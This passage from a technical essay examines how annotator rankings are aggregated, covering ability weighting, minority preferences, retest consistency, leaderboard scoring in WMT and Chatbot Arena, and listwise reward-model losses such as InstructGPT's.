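| Each detail annotator | 10% | 68% | 44% | 90% |

All ten are equally careful, but the three who prefer detail disagree with their colleagues more often than someone clicking at random, who would disagree 50% of the time. As in the earlier example of annotators who valued accuracy or tone, agreement measures closeness to the majority.

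P-TD gives each of the seven brevity annotators a weight of 1.7 and each of the three detail annotators a weight of 0.25, so one brevity annotator outweighs all three detail annotators combined. If five randomly chosen annotators rank each list, the detail annotators form a majority on one list in twelve. On those lists, the preference for detail usually prevails with equal weights but almost never does with P-TD's weights. This arguably matters little, since the detail annotators were in the majority there only by chance.

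The weights do more damage on lists where length plays no role. Suppose two answers are equally long and one contains a false claim. All three detail annotators and three of the other seven notice it, while four miss it. The correct answer wins six votes to four with equal weights but loses 5.9 to 6.8 with the P-TD weights. The EM estimate of 90% errors is worse still, because it corresponds to a weight of −2.2. A model that allows negative weights would count the detail annotators' three correct votes as evidence for the false answer.

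### Models with more than one order

A mixture model can represent the two groups. Let w be the share of annotators in group g and σ the group's order for problem i. The probability of all of annotator j's rankings is then

$$P(\pi_{1j},\dots,\pi_{Ij})=\sum_g w_g\prod_{i=1}^{I}\frac{e^{-\theta\,d(\pi_{ij},\,\sigma_{ig})}}{Z(\theta)}$$

EM alternates between assigning annotators to groups and estimating each group's orders. Once the two orders are roughly right, assigning annotators is easy, because each pair that an annotator orders in favour of the longer answer multiplies the odds that they belong to the detail group by nine. Three such pairs turn starting odds of 3 to 7 into about 312 to 1. The fitted model then has two orders per list, held by 70% and 30% of the annotators, and an estimated error rate of 10% for each of the ten annotators.

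However, because the two orders are exact opposites, a one-order model with negative abilities fits the same data equally well. Under that model, the three see the brevity order and report it backwards. Lists where length plays no role can distinguish the two explanations, because people who prefer detail will still rank a correct answer above a false one, while people who reverse everything will rank it below.

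Splitting annotators into groups also leaves less data for each order. If five of the ten rank each list, half of the lists have at most one ranking from the detail group. Adding groups never makes the fit worse, so fit alone would favour giving every annotator a separate group. Moreno, Teh and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing*, address this with a prior that allows new groups but discourages small ones. Their models still infer a single ground truth, so the groups describe different ways of making mistakes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and combines labels within each cluster. It sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators on any item. If all ten annotators ranked every list, that rule would give ten clusters.

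A model can also group annotators by what they report about themselves. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives every item one true label per group. An annotator either reports their own group's label or guesses, and the model estimates how often each person guesses. The researchers simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, who chose between two labels for each of 500 items. Each item received five annotations. As the groups differed on more items, five methods that assume one truth recovered the minority's labels less often, while NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their actual competence, against 0.58 for MACE, the most similar one-truth method.

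NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority. With five random annotators per item, about a third of the items have no minority label. NUTMEG also had the advantage of being given each person's group, and the simulated groups had no internal differences. People within real demographic groups do differ, and a preference for brevity may not vary with age or nationality.

Modelling each person separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict individual annotators' answers and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with others. On a 100-point scale, each additional standard deviation of disagreement added more than 200 to the mean squared error, which would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 24.5. The number of answers a person had given mattered much less than how much they agreed with others.

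### Telling error from disagreement

Some disagreement is error, and a mixture model may classify a few careless annotators as a minority with its own taste. Asking the same person again can help tell the two apart. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should measure how much annotators agree with themselves as well as with one another. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported a measure of annotators' agreement with themselves.

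In the example, every annotator would contradict their own earlier answer on 18% of pairs. If the ten shared one order and simply made more mistakes, they would contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. The gap between the two rates therefore measures stable differences. Let s be the rate at which people contradict themselves, D the average disagreement between two people, and d the share of pairs on which two people's own orders really differ. If everyone is equally careful and errors are independent,

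$$D=s+(1-2s)\,d$$

Here D is 47.9% and s is 18%, so d is 46.7%. This is correct, because 21 of the 45 pairs of annotators have opposite preferences.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When people saw a pair again much later, in reversed order, their rating never moved by more than one point. Agreement between people was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This looks like stable disagreement, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, and even two random ratings on a five-point scale are within one point of each other about half the time.

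In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), much of the disagreement between annotators was closer to error than to a stable difference of opinion. Three annotators scored how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts the correlations between them ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. When two of them scored the subset again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. Agreement would probably have improved somewhat by chance, because the subset seems to have included texts chosen for their large initial disagreements.

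*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in separating stability from accuracy, and a retest measures only stability. An annotator can repeat the same mistake on a retest, so a consistent ranking can't distinguish a misconception from a difference in values. A changed ranking doesn't prove a mistake either, because the annotator may like two answers equally or have changed their mind. The extra work of retesting may also cause errors, because tired annotators become careless.

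### Ratings without a preference behind them

People may also have no preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply an old finding from opinion research, that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. They distinguish these "non-attitudes" from preferences constructed on the spot, measurement faults and genuine preferences. They looked for them in two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

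Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated the same reply by the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as faults in measurement and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They judged this partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified every case involving a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude. The same words may also deserve different ratings at different points in a conversation. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are.

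The paper's overall rates of inconsistency are harder to interpret. It reports that 20% of similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent in one table and 55% in another, at the same similarity threshold. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs counted in the 20% figure, only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, people may simply have liked one reply better than another.

For PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts, the researchers also calculated an *inconsistency ratio*. They divided the variance of each annotator's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random, using themes with at least five rated prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts. Annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower average harm ratings (correlation −0.65), and the more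 consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. But the ratio doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt, and prompts on one theme can differ in harmfulness. Suppose an annotator rates five harmless prompts and five self-harm prompts of increasing severity. A strict annotator gives 100 to all five self-harm prompts and 0 to the rest, for a ratio of 0 and an average of 50. A lenient annotator gives 100 only to the two most severe prompts and 0 to the rest, for a ratio of about 1.7 and an average of 20. Both apply a fixed threshold with perfect consistency, yet the lenient one looks more erratic than chance. Some of the −0.65 could arise this way.

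The researchers then simulated the effect on aggregation. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if the majority rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers also state that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but they don't explain how this relates to the two counts. They don't report a comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts change by chance.

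The changes don't show which verdicts are better. If the ratio partly measures leniency, filtering by it removes people with a more permissive standard, just as ability weights discount the three who prefer detail. Genuine retests would be safer. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but too few to compare two careful people.

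### What the annotators are for

Even perfectly separating error from disagreement wouldn't determine how much the minority should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this depends on the annotators' role. They may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the public.

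Coyne mainly discusses yes-or-no judgments and choices between two answers, where one can keep either only the winning answer or the share of annotators who chose each. For full rankings, the closest equivalents are a single consensus order and the share of annotators who hold each order. The last column of the table extends Coyne's argument to ability weights.

| Role | Aggregation that Coyne supports | Weights based on ability |
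|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | one winner, with disagreement treated as noise | suitable if ability means agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | one winner is usually enough | suitable if errors are independent |
| Evidence about a community's views | shares, from a representative group | unsuitable if they penalise minority views |
| Authority | majority rule as a starting point, subject to arguments about fairness | hard to justify, since standing doesn't depend on accuracy |

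If the ten annotators are meant to extend the judgment of designers who want short answers, it is correct to give a low weight to the three who prefer detail. If the designers want detail, those three are the best annotators and the majority is wrong. Agreement among the ten cannot reveal this, so the designers would need to rank some lists themselves. If the aim is to learn what users like, the result should be that 70% prefer brevity and 30% prefer detail. Coyne also allows giving groups additional weight when annotators provide evidence about a community's views or have authority themselves.

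Developers have assigned different roles to annotators. Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project as extension, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model with their own preferences and selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with the researchers. That same year, Anthropic researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter workers by agreement, which fits the evidence role better.

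Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. If an organisation recruits a representative group and then removes the people who disagree with its staff, the group is no longer representative. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments on separate questions, for example treating a medical dose as a matter of fact and tone as the designers' choice. This leaves open how to rank a correct but unfriendly answer against a friendly one with a small mistake. Coyne acknowledges the problem and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle such conflicts.

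### How strongly people feel

The share of people who prefer an answer doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study a population in which different types of user score answers differently. They want a model to favour answers with a high average score across users.

In one of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer answer Y, scoring it 1 and answer X 0.5. The other 10% find Y offensive and score it −10, but also give X 0.5. The average score is therefore 0.5 for X and −0.1 for Y. But if users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, Y wins 56% of the comparisons. A population in which everyone prefers Y by 0.24 points would produce the same 56%. If nobody records who made which comparison, the two datasets are indistinguishable, even though X has the higher average score in the first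 population and Y has it in the second.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the order by average score from such anonymous comparisons. This limit affects reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With enough data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda score, their chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

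The Borda order can differ from the order by average score when users disagree about how long a summary should be. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average score of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks them first. The Borda order also depends on which alternatives appear in the data. For 306 of 1,519 opinion survey questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the order. With full rankings, every answer is compared equally often with every other answer in its list, but the order still depends on which answers are in the list.

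Knowing which answers came from the same person helps show whether users differ. In the offensive-answer example, a user asked twice chooses Y both times with a probability of 35%, compared with 31% in the population where everyone agrees. Shirali and colleagues use such linked answers to estimate how much users differ and to make an approximate correction to DPO. The usual datasets of full rankings already link answers across lists, because they record an identifier for each annotator.

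If every type of user judges every pair, DPO can in theory learn the best model exactly, but only by discarding all comparisons on which the types disagree. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any training objective of this form that learns the best model must discard those comparisons. In a test with three simulated types, training on unanimous comparisons raised agreement with the average score from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The researchers redrew the simulated answers until all three types agreed, a process real annotators would probably not tolerate. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

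Averaging scores across people is valid only if one point means the same for everyone. From comparisons, we can estimate only the product of a person's ability and the score gap, so someone who always picks the longer answer may feel strongly about detail or may just read attentively. If we average the fitted scores, we treat the attentive reader as caring more.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

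The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more items, no rule for combining people's rankings into one can meet all four of the following conditions. The rule must work for every combination of rankings. It must put A above B if everyone does. Its order of A and B must depend only on how people ordered those two items. No single person may always determine the result.

Borda count fails the condition about A and B. In the first section's example, removing a weak third answer reversed the top two. The Kemeny rule can fail it when majority preferences form a cycle. No rule for combining preferences avoids every such failure, so an organisation has to choose which failures it can accept.

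The theorem doesn't show how often majority cycles happen. If answers differ only in length, and each annotator has a favourite length and likes answers less the further their length is from it, an odd number of annotators can never produce a majority cycle. Majority votes on each pair then give a complete order and meet all the theorem's conditions except the requirement that the method work for every combination of rankings.

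The theorem also doesn't show that no true order exists. Cities have an order by population however people rank them. When rankings are evidence about a fact, the condition about A and B isn't clearly desirable, because how people rank A and B against C can help show which of the two is larger.

Arrow's theorem is also not the main reason average scores can't be recovered from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues use a relative of the theorem in one of their proofs, but their result holds even when there are only two answers. In that case, a majority vote among an odd number of people satisfies all of Arrow's conditions and still picks the answer that a tenth of the users find offensive.

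## Ranking AI models by human judgment

A leaderboard of AI models needs two rounds of aggregation. The first combines several people's rankings of the answers to one prompt into a single ranking. The second combines these combined rankings, from hundreds or thousands of prompts, into one ranking of the models.

### From answers to models

Combining the votes on each prompt first can discard information needed to combine the results across prompts. Suppose five annotators compare models A and B on three prompts. A wins two prompts by three votes to two and loses the third by five votes to none. A leads by two prompts to one if only the winner of each prompt counts, but B leads by nine votes to six if every vote counts.

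A third option is to keep the probability that A gave the better answer to each prompt. If annotators are right two times in three and both models start with even odds, that probability is 2/3 after a 3–2 win for A and 1/33 after a 0–5 defeat. The expected number of prompts on which A gave the better answer is then 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/33 = 1.36 out of three, so B is ahead.

In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested a two-round method with four AI judges and 30 models. For each question, they added up the judges' pairwise votes and looked for the order that contradicts the fewest of them (the Kemeny rule). They then merged the orders for all questions. The Spearman correlation with the benchmark's own ranking averaged 0.73 across five merging rules. It fell to 0.67 when they turned each judge's votes into a separate order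 before combining the judges. The choice of merging rule mattered even more, with correlations ranging from 0.67 to 0.77.

Differences in annotator ability can reverse the ranking of two close models. Suppose careful annotators prefer model A's answers to model C's 75% of the time, and model B's to model C's 70% of the time, so A is slightly better than B. If these annotators compare only B with C, while annotators with half their ability compare A with C, A will beat C only 63% of the time, because halving the ability halves the log odds. A leaderboard that weights all annotators equally will then rank B above A, however many votes it collects.

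This reversal can't happen if everyone judges every pair of models equally often, because lower ability then pulls all win rates towards 50% without changing their order. Full rankings provide this balance if each list contains an answer from every model. But they don't protect against bias. Suppose careful annotators prefer A to B on 55% of prompts, but half of the votes come from people who always choose the longer answer, and B's answer is longer on 60% of prompts. A then gets 47.5% of the votes, so B leads.

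### Ranking translations at WMT

From 2007 to 2016, the annual machine translation contest WMT used human rankings of translated sentences. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes the final year of this method. Annotators saw a sentence, a human translation of it and the outputs of up to five anonymous systems, and ranked the outputs from best to worst. Ties were allowed, so these were not strictly full rankings. The 150 annotators came from 33 research groups, and each competing team had to contribute. Together they produced 32,499 rankings in about 939 hours.

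As many as 20 systems competed in one language direction, so each ranking covered only some of them. The organisers split every ranking into pairs and pooled the pairs from all sentences, rather than calculating a consensus for each sentence. Several systems often produced identical translations. Annotators saw such a translation once, and its rank counted for all of those systems, which raised the total from about 325,000 comparisons to 569,287.

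The simplest way to score systems is by the share of comparisons they win, but this favours a system that happens to meet weak opponents. Bojar and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis that found this kind of bias in WMT. From 2014 the contest used TrueSkill, a rating method developed for online games, which accounts for the strength of opponents. The organisers ran it on 1,000 random resamples of the data and recorded the range of ranks each system received. Systems with overlapping ranges shared a place. In German to English, for example, one system from the University of Edinburgh came first and the next six tied for second.

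The organisers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{P(\text{agree})-P(\text{agree by chance})}{1-P(\text{agree by chance})}$$

The table shows the averages over all language directions.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.330 | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.405 | 0.357 |
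| Same annotator twice | 0.407 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.529 |

If chance agreement is 36%, which is plausible with three possible outcomes (better, worse or tied), the 2016 figures mean that two annotators agreed on about 59% of comparisons and that annotators repeated their own judgments on about 70%. The annotators were mostly specialists, since the contest had stopped using crowd workers for ranking after 2013. Difficulty also affected the figures. Agreement on Czech-to-English translation fell from 0.458 to 0.244 in one year, and Bojar and colleagues note that the 2016 contest included several Czech systems of very similar quality.

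### Why WMT dropped the format

In 2016 the organisers also tried *direct assessment*, in which a person sees one translation at a time and rates it from 0 to 100. It became the main method the following year. Raters compare the output with a human translation in the same language, so they don't need to know the source language. They don't see competing outputs, so these can't affect the rating. The organisers also rescaled each person's ratings by that person's average and spread, which removes much of the difference in how people use the scale. Rankings avoid that difference, which had been one of their main advantages.

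Annotation time was another reason. In *Direct Assessment*, Graham (2016) estimated that ranking took about eight hours of work per system, while 500 direct ratings would take about two and a half hours and agree closely with the rankings. The saving comes mostly from judging fewer translations, since eight hours of ranking covers about 1,500, three times as many as Graham thought necessary for direct assessment. The time per translation was similar, at 21 seconds for ranking (104 seconds for a set of five) and 18 seconds for direct rating.

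That estimate may be optimistic. The 2016 trial kept an average of about 2,700 ratings of meaning per system, so its close agreement with the rankings doesn't show that 500 are enough. The trial also used crowd workers, whom the organisers checked by replacing part of some translations with unrelated words. They discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't score the damaged versions reliably lower. Of the 1,307 workers who rated meaning, 735 passed, and about half of all the ratings remained. If 500 ratings are needed after this check, collecting them would take closer to five hours per system.

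The damaged translations work like the gold questions described earlier. They don't rely on agreement between annotators, but they mainly catch people who aren't reading.

### An ability for every voter

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, compares pairs instead of lists. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. A common way to score such votes is the Elo system from chess, which updates a model's rating R after every vote:

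$$R'=R+K\,(W-P)$$

Here W is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, P is the chance of winning that the current ratings predict, and K sets the step size. Because the ratings change after each vote, the final ratings depend on the order in which the votes are processed.

Liu and colleagues removed this problem by fitting all votes at once. Their full method, am-ELO, also multiplies the gap between two models' scores by the annotator's ability. The abilities must add up to one so that the method doesn't return the reversed ranking. When they left out this constraint and ran the method from five random starting points, two runs gave one order and three gave its reverse.

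am-ELO can compare annotators who judged different prompts, because the same models appear in all the prompts. But each annotator has to vote often. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 votes on Chatbot Arena and kept only annotators with at least 50 votes. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes, or 13% of the total. On these data, modelling annotators' ability reduced the squared error in predicting votes from 0.1234 to 0.1208. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 0.003 for each figure, which is as large as the reduction.

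The benefit was clearer when the researchers tampered with the votes of up to half of the annotators. They reversed the votes, turned them all into ties, applied a disturbance they call random, or mixed the three. They then counted how many of the 190 pairs of models changed order from the original ranking. Turning votes into ties had little effect on any method. In the other three tests, about 30% as many pairs changed order under am-ELO as under standard Elo.

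Nearly all the disturbed annotators received a negative ability, and the method scored at least 90% at identifying them, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. However, the "random" disturbance always changes the original choice, turning a vote for A into either a tie or a vote for B. This partly reverses the annotator's votes, which makes the annotator easier to detect than one who really clicks at random. An annotator clicking at random would have an ability around zero, close to that of a conscientious annotator who finds the models hard to tell apart.

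### The same model for AI judges

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* applies the same formula to panels of AI judges, but allows only positive abilities. In the simulations described earlier, equal weights produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as votes accumulated. This happens because equal weights count two judges' votes the same even if one judge has an ability of 3 and the other guesses.

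| True gap between two models | Able judge prefers the better one | Average of both judges | Gap that fits the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 74.9% | 1.09 |

Doubling the true gap hardly changes the estimate, because the guessing judge keeps the average below 75%. More data shrinks the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate. Because the simulated judges saw all pairs equally often, equal weights would still have ranked the models correctly with enough data. The simulations therefore show that equal weighting can give misleading scores and margins of error, but not that it can put the models in the wrong order.

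On real data, the gains were modest. The five models from the MT-Bench benchmark differed widely in quality, and weighted and equal votes ranked them in the same order. On UltraFeedback, the weighted scores correlated strongly with the dataset's ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Those ratings also come from an AI model, so this correlation doesn't show that the scores match human preferences.

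In one test, ten AI judges evaluated answers from 20 models on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation between their combined ranking and the ranking from human votes was 0.970 when the judges were weighted equally and 0.996 when they were weighted by estimated ability. For 20 models, these correspond to sums of squared rank differences of 40 and 6, so the improvement is real but affects only a few places. Weighting by ability moved GPT-4 from third to first, which the paper presents as a correction. The weighted result is better read as a tie, because GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the next model, Claude-v1, scored 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21.

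The paper also reports that weighting made the confidence intervals 5% narrower on Chatbot Arena. However, the weighted scores span a smaller range (−0.58 to 0.73) than the unweighted ones (−0.82 to 1.11). Relative to these ranges, the weighted intervals are about 40% wider.

The explanation for misleading margins also holds for human annotators, and the paper suggests using the model for panels of medical experts. The ability estimates are harder to apply to people, because most visitors to a public leaderboard vote only a few times, while each judge in a panel of ten or twenty AIs can produce thousands of votes. People also get tired, and some misread the instructions and vote in reverse. A model that allows only positive abilities can't represent annotators who vote in reverse.

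### Strict, lenient and adversarial annotators

A single ability number doesn't distinguish an annotator who is consistently strict or lenient from one who makes random errors, but a confusion matrix does. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses one confusion matrix per annotator, as in the Dawid–Skene method, for labels with three levels: incorrect, partly correct and correct. Dawid–Skene would normally choose the most likely level for each answer. STABLEVAL instead keeps the probabilities of all three levels and uses them to calculate the answer's expected credit, like the third option in the example of three prompts. A model's score is the average credit of its answers.

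The researchers simulated groups in which up to 40% of annotators were adversarial, strict or lenient. The table shows the results at 40%. The error is the mean squared error of the models' scores, multiplied by 1,000. The last three columns show how many pairs of models were in the correct order.

| 40% of annotators | Error: majority vote | Error: Dawid–Skene | Error: STABLEVAL | Order: majority vote | Order: Dawid–Skene | Order: STABLEVAL |
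|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Strict | 3.65 | 1.69 | 2.60 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Lenient | 4.44 | 1.87 | 2.86 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Modelling annotators with Dawid–Skene more than halved the error in the scores, but majority vote still ordered nearly all the models correctly. A strict or lenient annotator shifts every model's score in the same direction, which has little effect on the ranking as long as all annotators judge a similar mix of models. Keeping the probabilities did not always reduce the error. With three labels per answer, STABLEVAL had a larger error than majority vote (5.7 against 4.8), although the paper describes it as consistently better.

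Bonagiri and colleagues argue that a ranking should above all be stable, changing little when a different subset of annotators votes. On MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had judged six models, the standard deviation of a model's rank was 0.26 places under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. With all annotators included, the three methods gave the same order. On a set of medical summaries with only two annotators, STABLEVAL was less stable than the other methods, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 0.50. Stability also doesn't prove accuracy, since a method can produce the same wrong order whichever annotators vote.

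### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Testing every subset would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The changes they report are certain because they recalculated the scores, but removing a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough.

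| Dataset | Who voted | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | mostly experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them lifted it above another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have a large effect because, under the Elo formula, if a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating 19 times as much as a win raises it. The Bradley–Terry scores on these leaderboards behave similarly. A voter who clicks at random produces an upset in half of such uneven contests, so a few careless voters can distort the rankings disproportionately.

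Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the votes that mattered most to the ranking, and removing two votes at random would almost never change it. Their result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Reporting ties, as WMT did, avoids only part of the problem. On some leaderboards, a model that was alone in first place even after allowing for uncertainty lost that position when a small share of votes was removed.

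The researchers suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. Another likely reason is that it compares only six models, most of them far apart in quality, whereas Chatbot Arena includes several versions of the same model. The comparison can't separate these explanations. With AI judges instead of human ones, changing first place took nine votes rather than two on Chatbot Arena but only 40 of 2,400 on MT-Bench, so neither human nor AI judges consistently produced more robust rankings.

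Huang and colleagues also cite studies of bad votes rather than missing ones. In one, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In another, a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking.

The Chatbot Arena scoring formula that Huang and colleagues reproduce doesn't account for voter quality. It gives every win or loss a weight of two and treats a tie as one win and one loss. The defences they mention, such as requiring users to log in, limiting how often they vote and detecting malicious votes, are aimed at manipulation and wouldn't stop an honest but careless user. To improve the quality of votes, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, removing uninformative prompts and sending specialised prompts to people who know the subject.

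### Lists or pairs

The ten comparisons in a ranking of five answers aren't worth ten separate votes, because one misjudged answer affects four of them. For answers of nearly equal quality, Thurstone's model allows an exact comparison. A ranking of k answers contains as much information about their quality as

$$\frac{3k(k-1)}{2(k+1)}$$

separate votes spread evenly over the same pairs, if annotators judge each answer equally well in both formats. The last column of the table shows how much noisier people's impressions could become in a list before the saving in reading disappeared.

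| Answers in the list | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in separate votes | Answers read for those votes | Extra noise that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 41% |
| 7 | 21 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 45 | 12.3 | 24.5 | 57% |

Ranking a list of five therefore halves the reading. The saving is larger when the prompt is long, because the annotator reads the prompt once instead of five times. But an analyst who treats the ten pairs it produces as independent will report margins of error about 30% too small. WMT's ranges of ranks would also be too narrow if the organisers resampled single pairs instead of whole rankings, and they don't say which they did.

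It is harder to establish whether people judge answers less precisely in lists than in pairs. According to *Manual Metrics*, an online bibliography on the evaluation of translations, Vilar and colleagues argued in 2007 that comparing two systems at a time leads to higher agreement, both between annotators and within the same annotator. That favours pairs, but they require twice as much reading. Pairs are most likely to be worth the extra reading when answers are very long, because annotators who have to remember five of them may start to skim.

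Hu and colleagues had one model generate ten answers per question and then choose the best, either from the whole list at once or by comparing pairs. Across five benchmarks, its choices averaged 52.2 with the list and 53.1 with pairs. The list was slightly better on two and worse on three. Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 judgments instead of one, which is a lot of extra work for a gain of about one point. The gap grew to nearly three points when they also removed contradictions from the pairwise votes.

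Such contradictions are common. Even GPT-4o produced at least one cycle on 64% of programming questions when it compared ten answers in pairs. But each question involves 45 pairs, so a judge who made independent errors on only 3% of them would produce cycles about as often.

The best format also depends on what the leaderboard is for. To order five models of similar quality, ranking five answers at once gives about twice as much information for each answer read as comparing answers in pairs. But if the only question is which of the two leading models is better, comparing just those two gives twice as much information per answer as ranking them with three others, because the annotator spends no time on answers that hardly affect the result.

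## Training on human rankings: reward models and RLHF

Human rankings can be used to train models as well as to compare finished ones on a leaderboard. RLHF trains a reward model on the rankings and then trains the language model on the reward model's scores, so errors in the rankings can affect the language model.

### From a ranked list to a training loss

Suppose an annotator ranks four answers to one prompt in the order ABCD. The usual method splits the ranking into six pairs and applies the Bradley–Terry model to each. If r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, training minimises

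$$-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i\text{ above }j}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The alternative is to keep the list whole and minimise the negative logarithm of its Plackett–Luce probability, with r as each answer's score.

Both losses fall when answers higher in the ranking get higher scores, but they treat mistakes differently. Suppose the current scores of A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the annotator misreads D and ranks it first. The ranking DABC has A, B and C in the right order, but three of its six pairs are wrong. Treating the pairs as independent counts the same mistake three times and makes DABC about 400 times less probable than ABCD. Under Plackett–Luce it is only 20 times less probable, because the annotator made one bad choice, for first place, and chose sensibly after that.

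Dividing by six gives the whole list the weight of a single comparison, which prevents the overcounting. But dividing by the number of pairs also gives a list of nine answers the same weight as a list of four. Under the leaderboard formula in the previous section, the longer list is worth about 10.8 separate votes and the shorter one 3.6.

Other listwise losses weight the pairs within a list. *LiPO* (2024) gives a pair more weight if swapping its two answers would make the ranking much worse, so mistakes near the top matter most. This may extract more information from a correct list, but it doesn't help if the annotator put the wrong answer on top.

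### How InstructGPT used rankings

For OpenAI's InstructGPT project, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) asked contractors to rank four to nine answers per prompt, which collected comparisons faster than showing two answers at a time. The 33,000 training prompts would have given roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. An answer in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times. The researchers then processed all pairs from a prompt together, using the averaged loss above. This stopped the overfitting, and the model had to process each answer only once.

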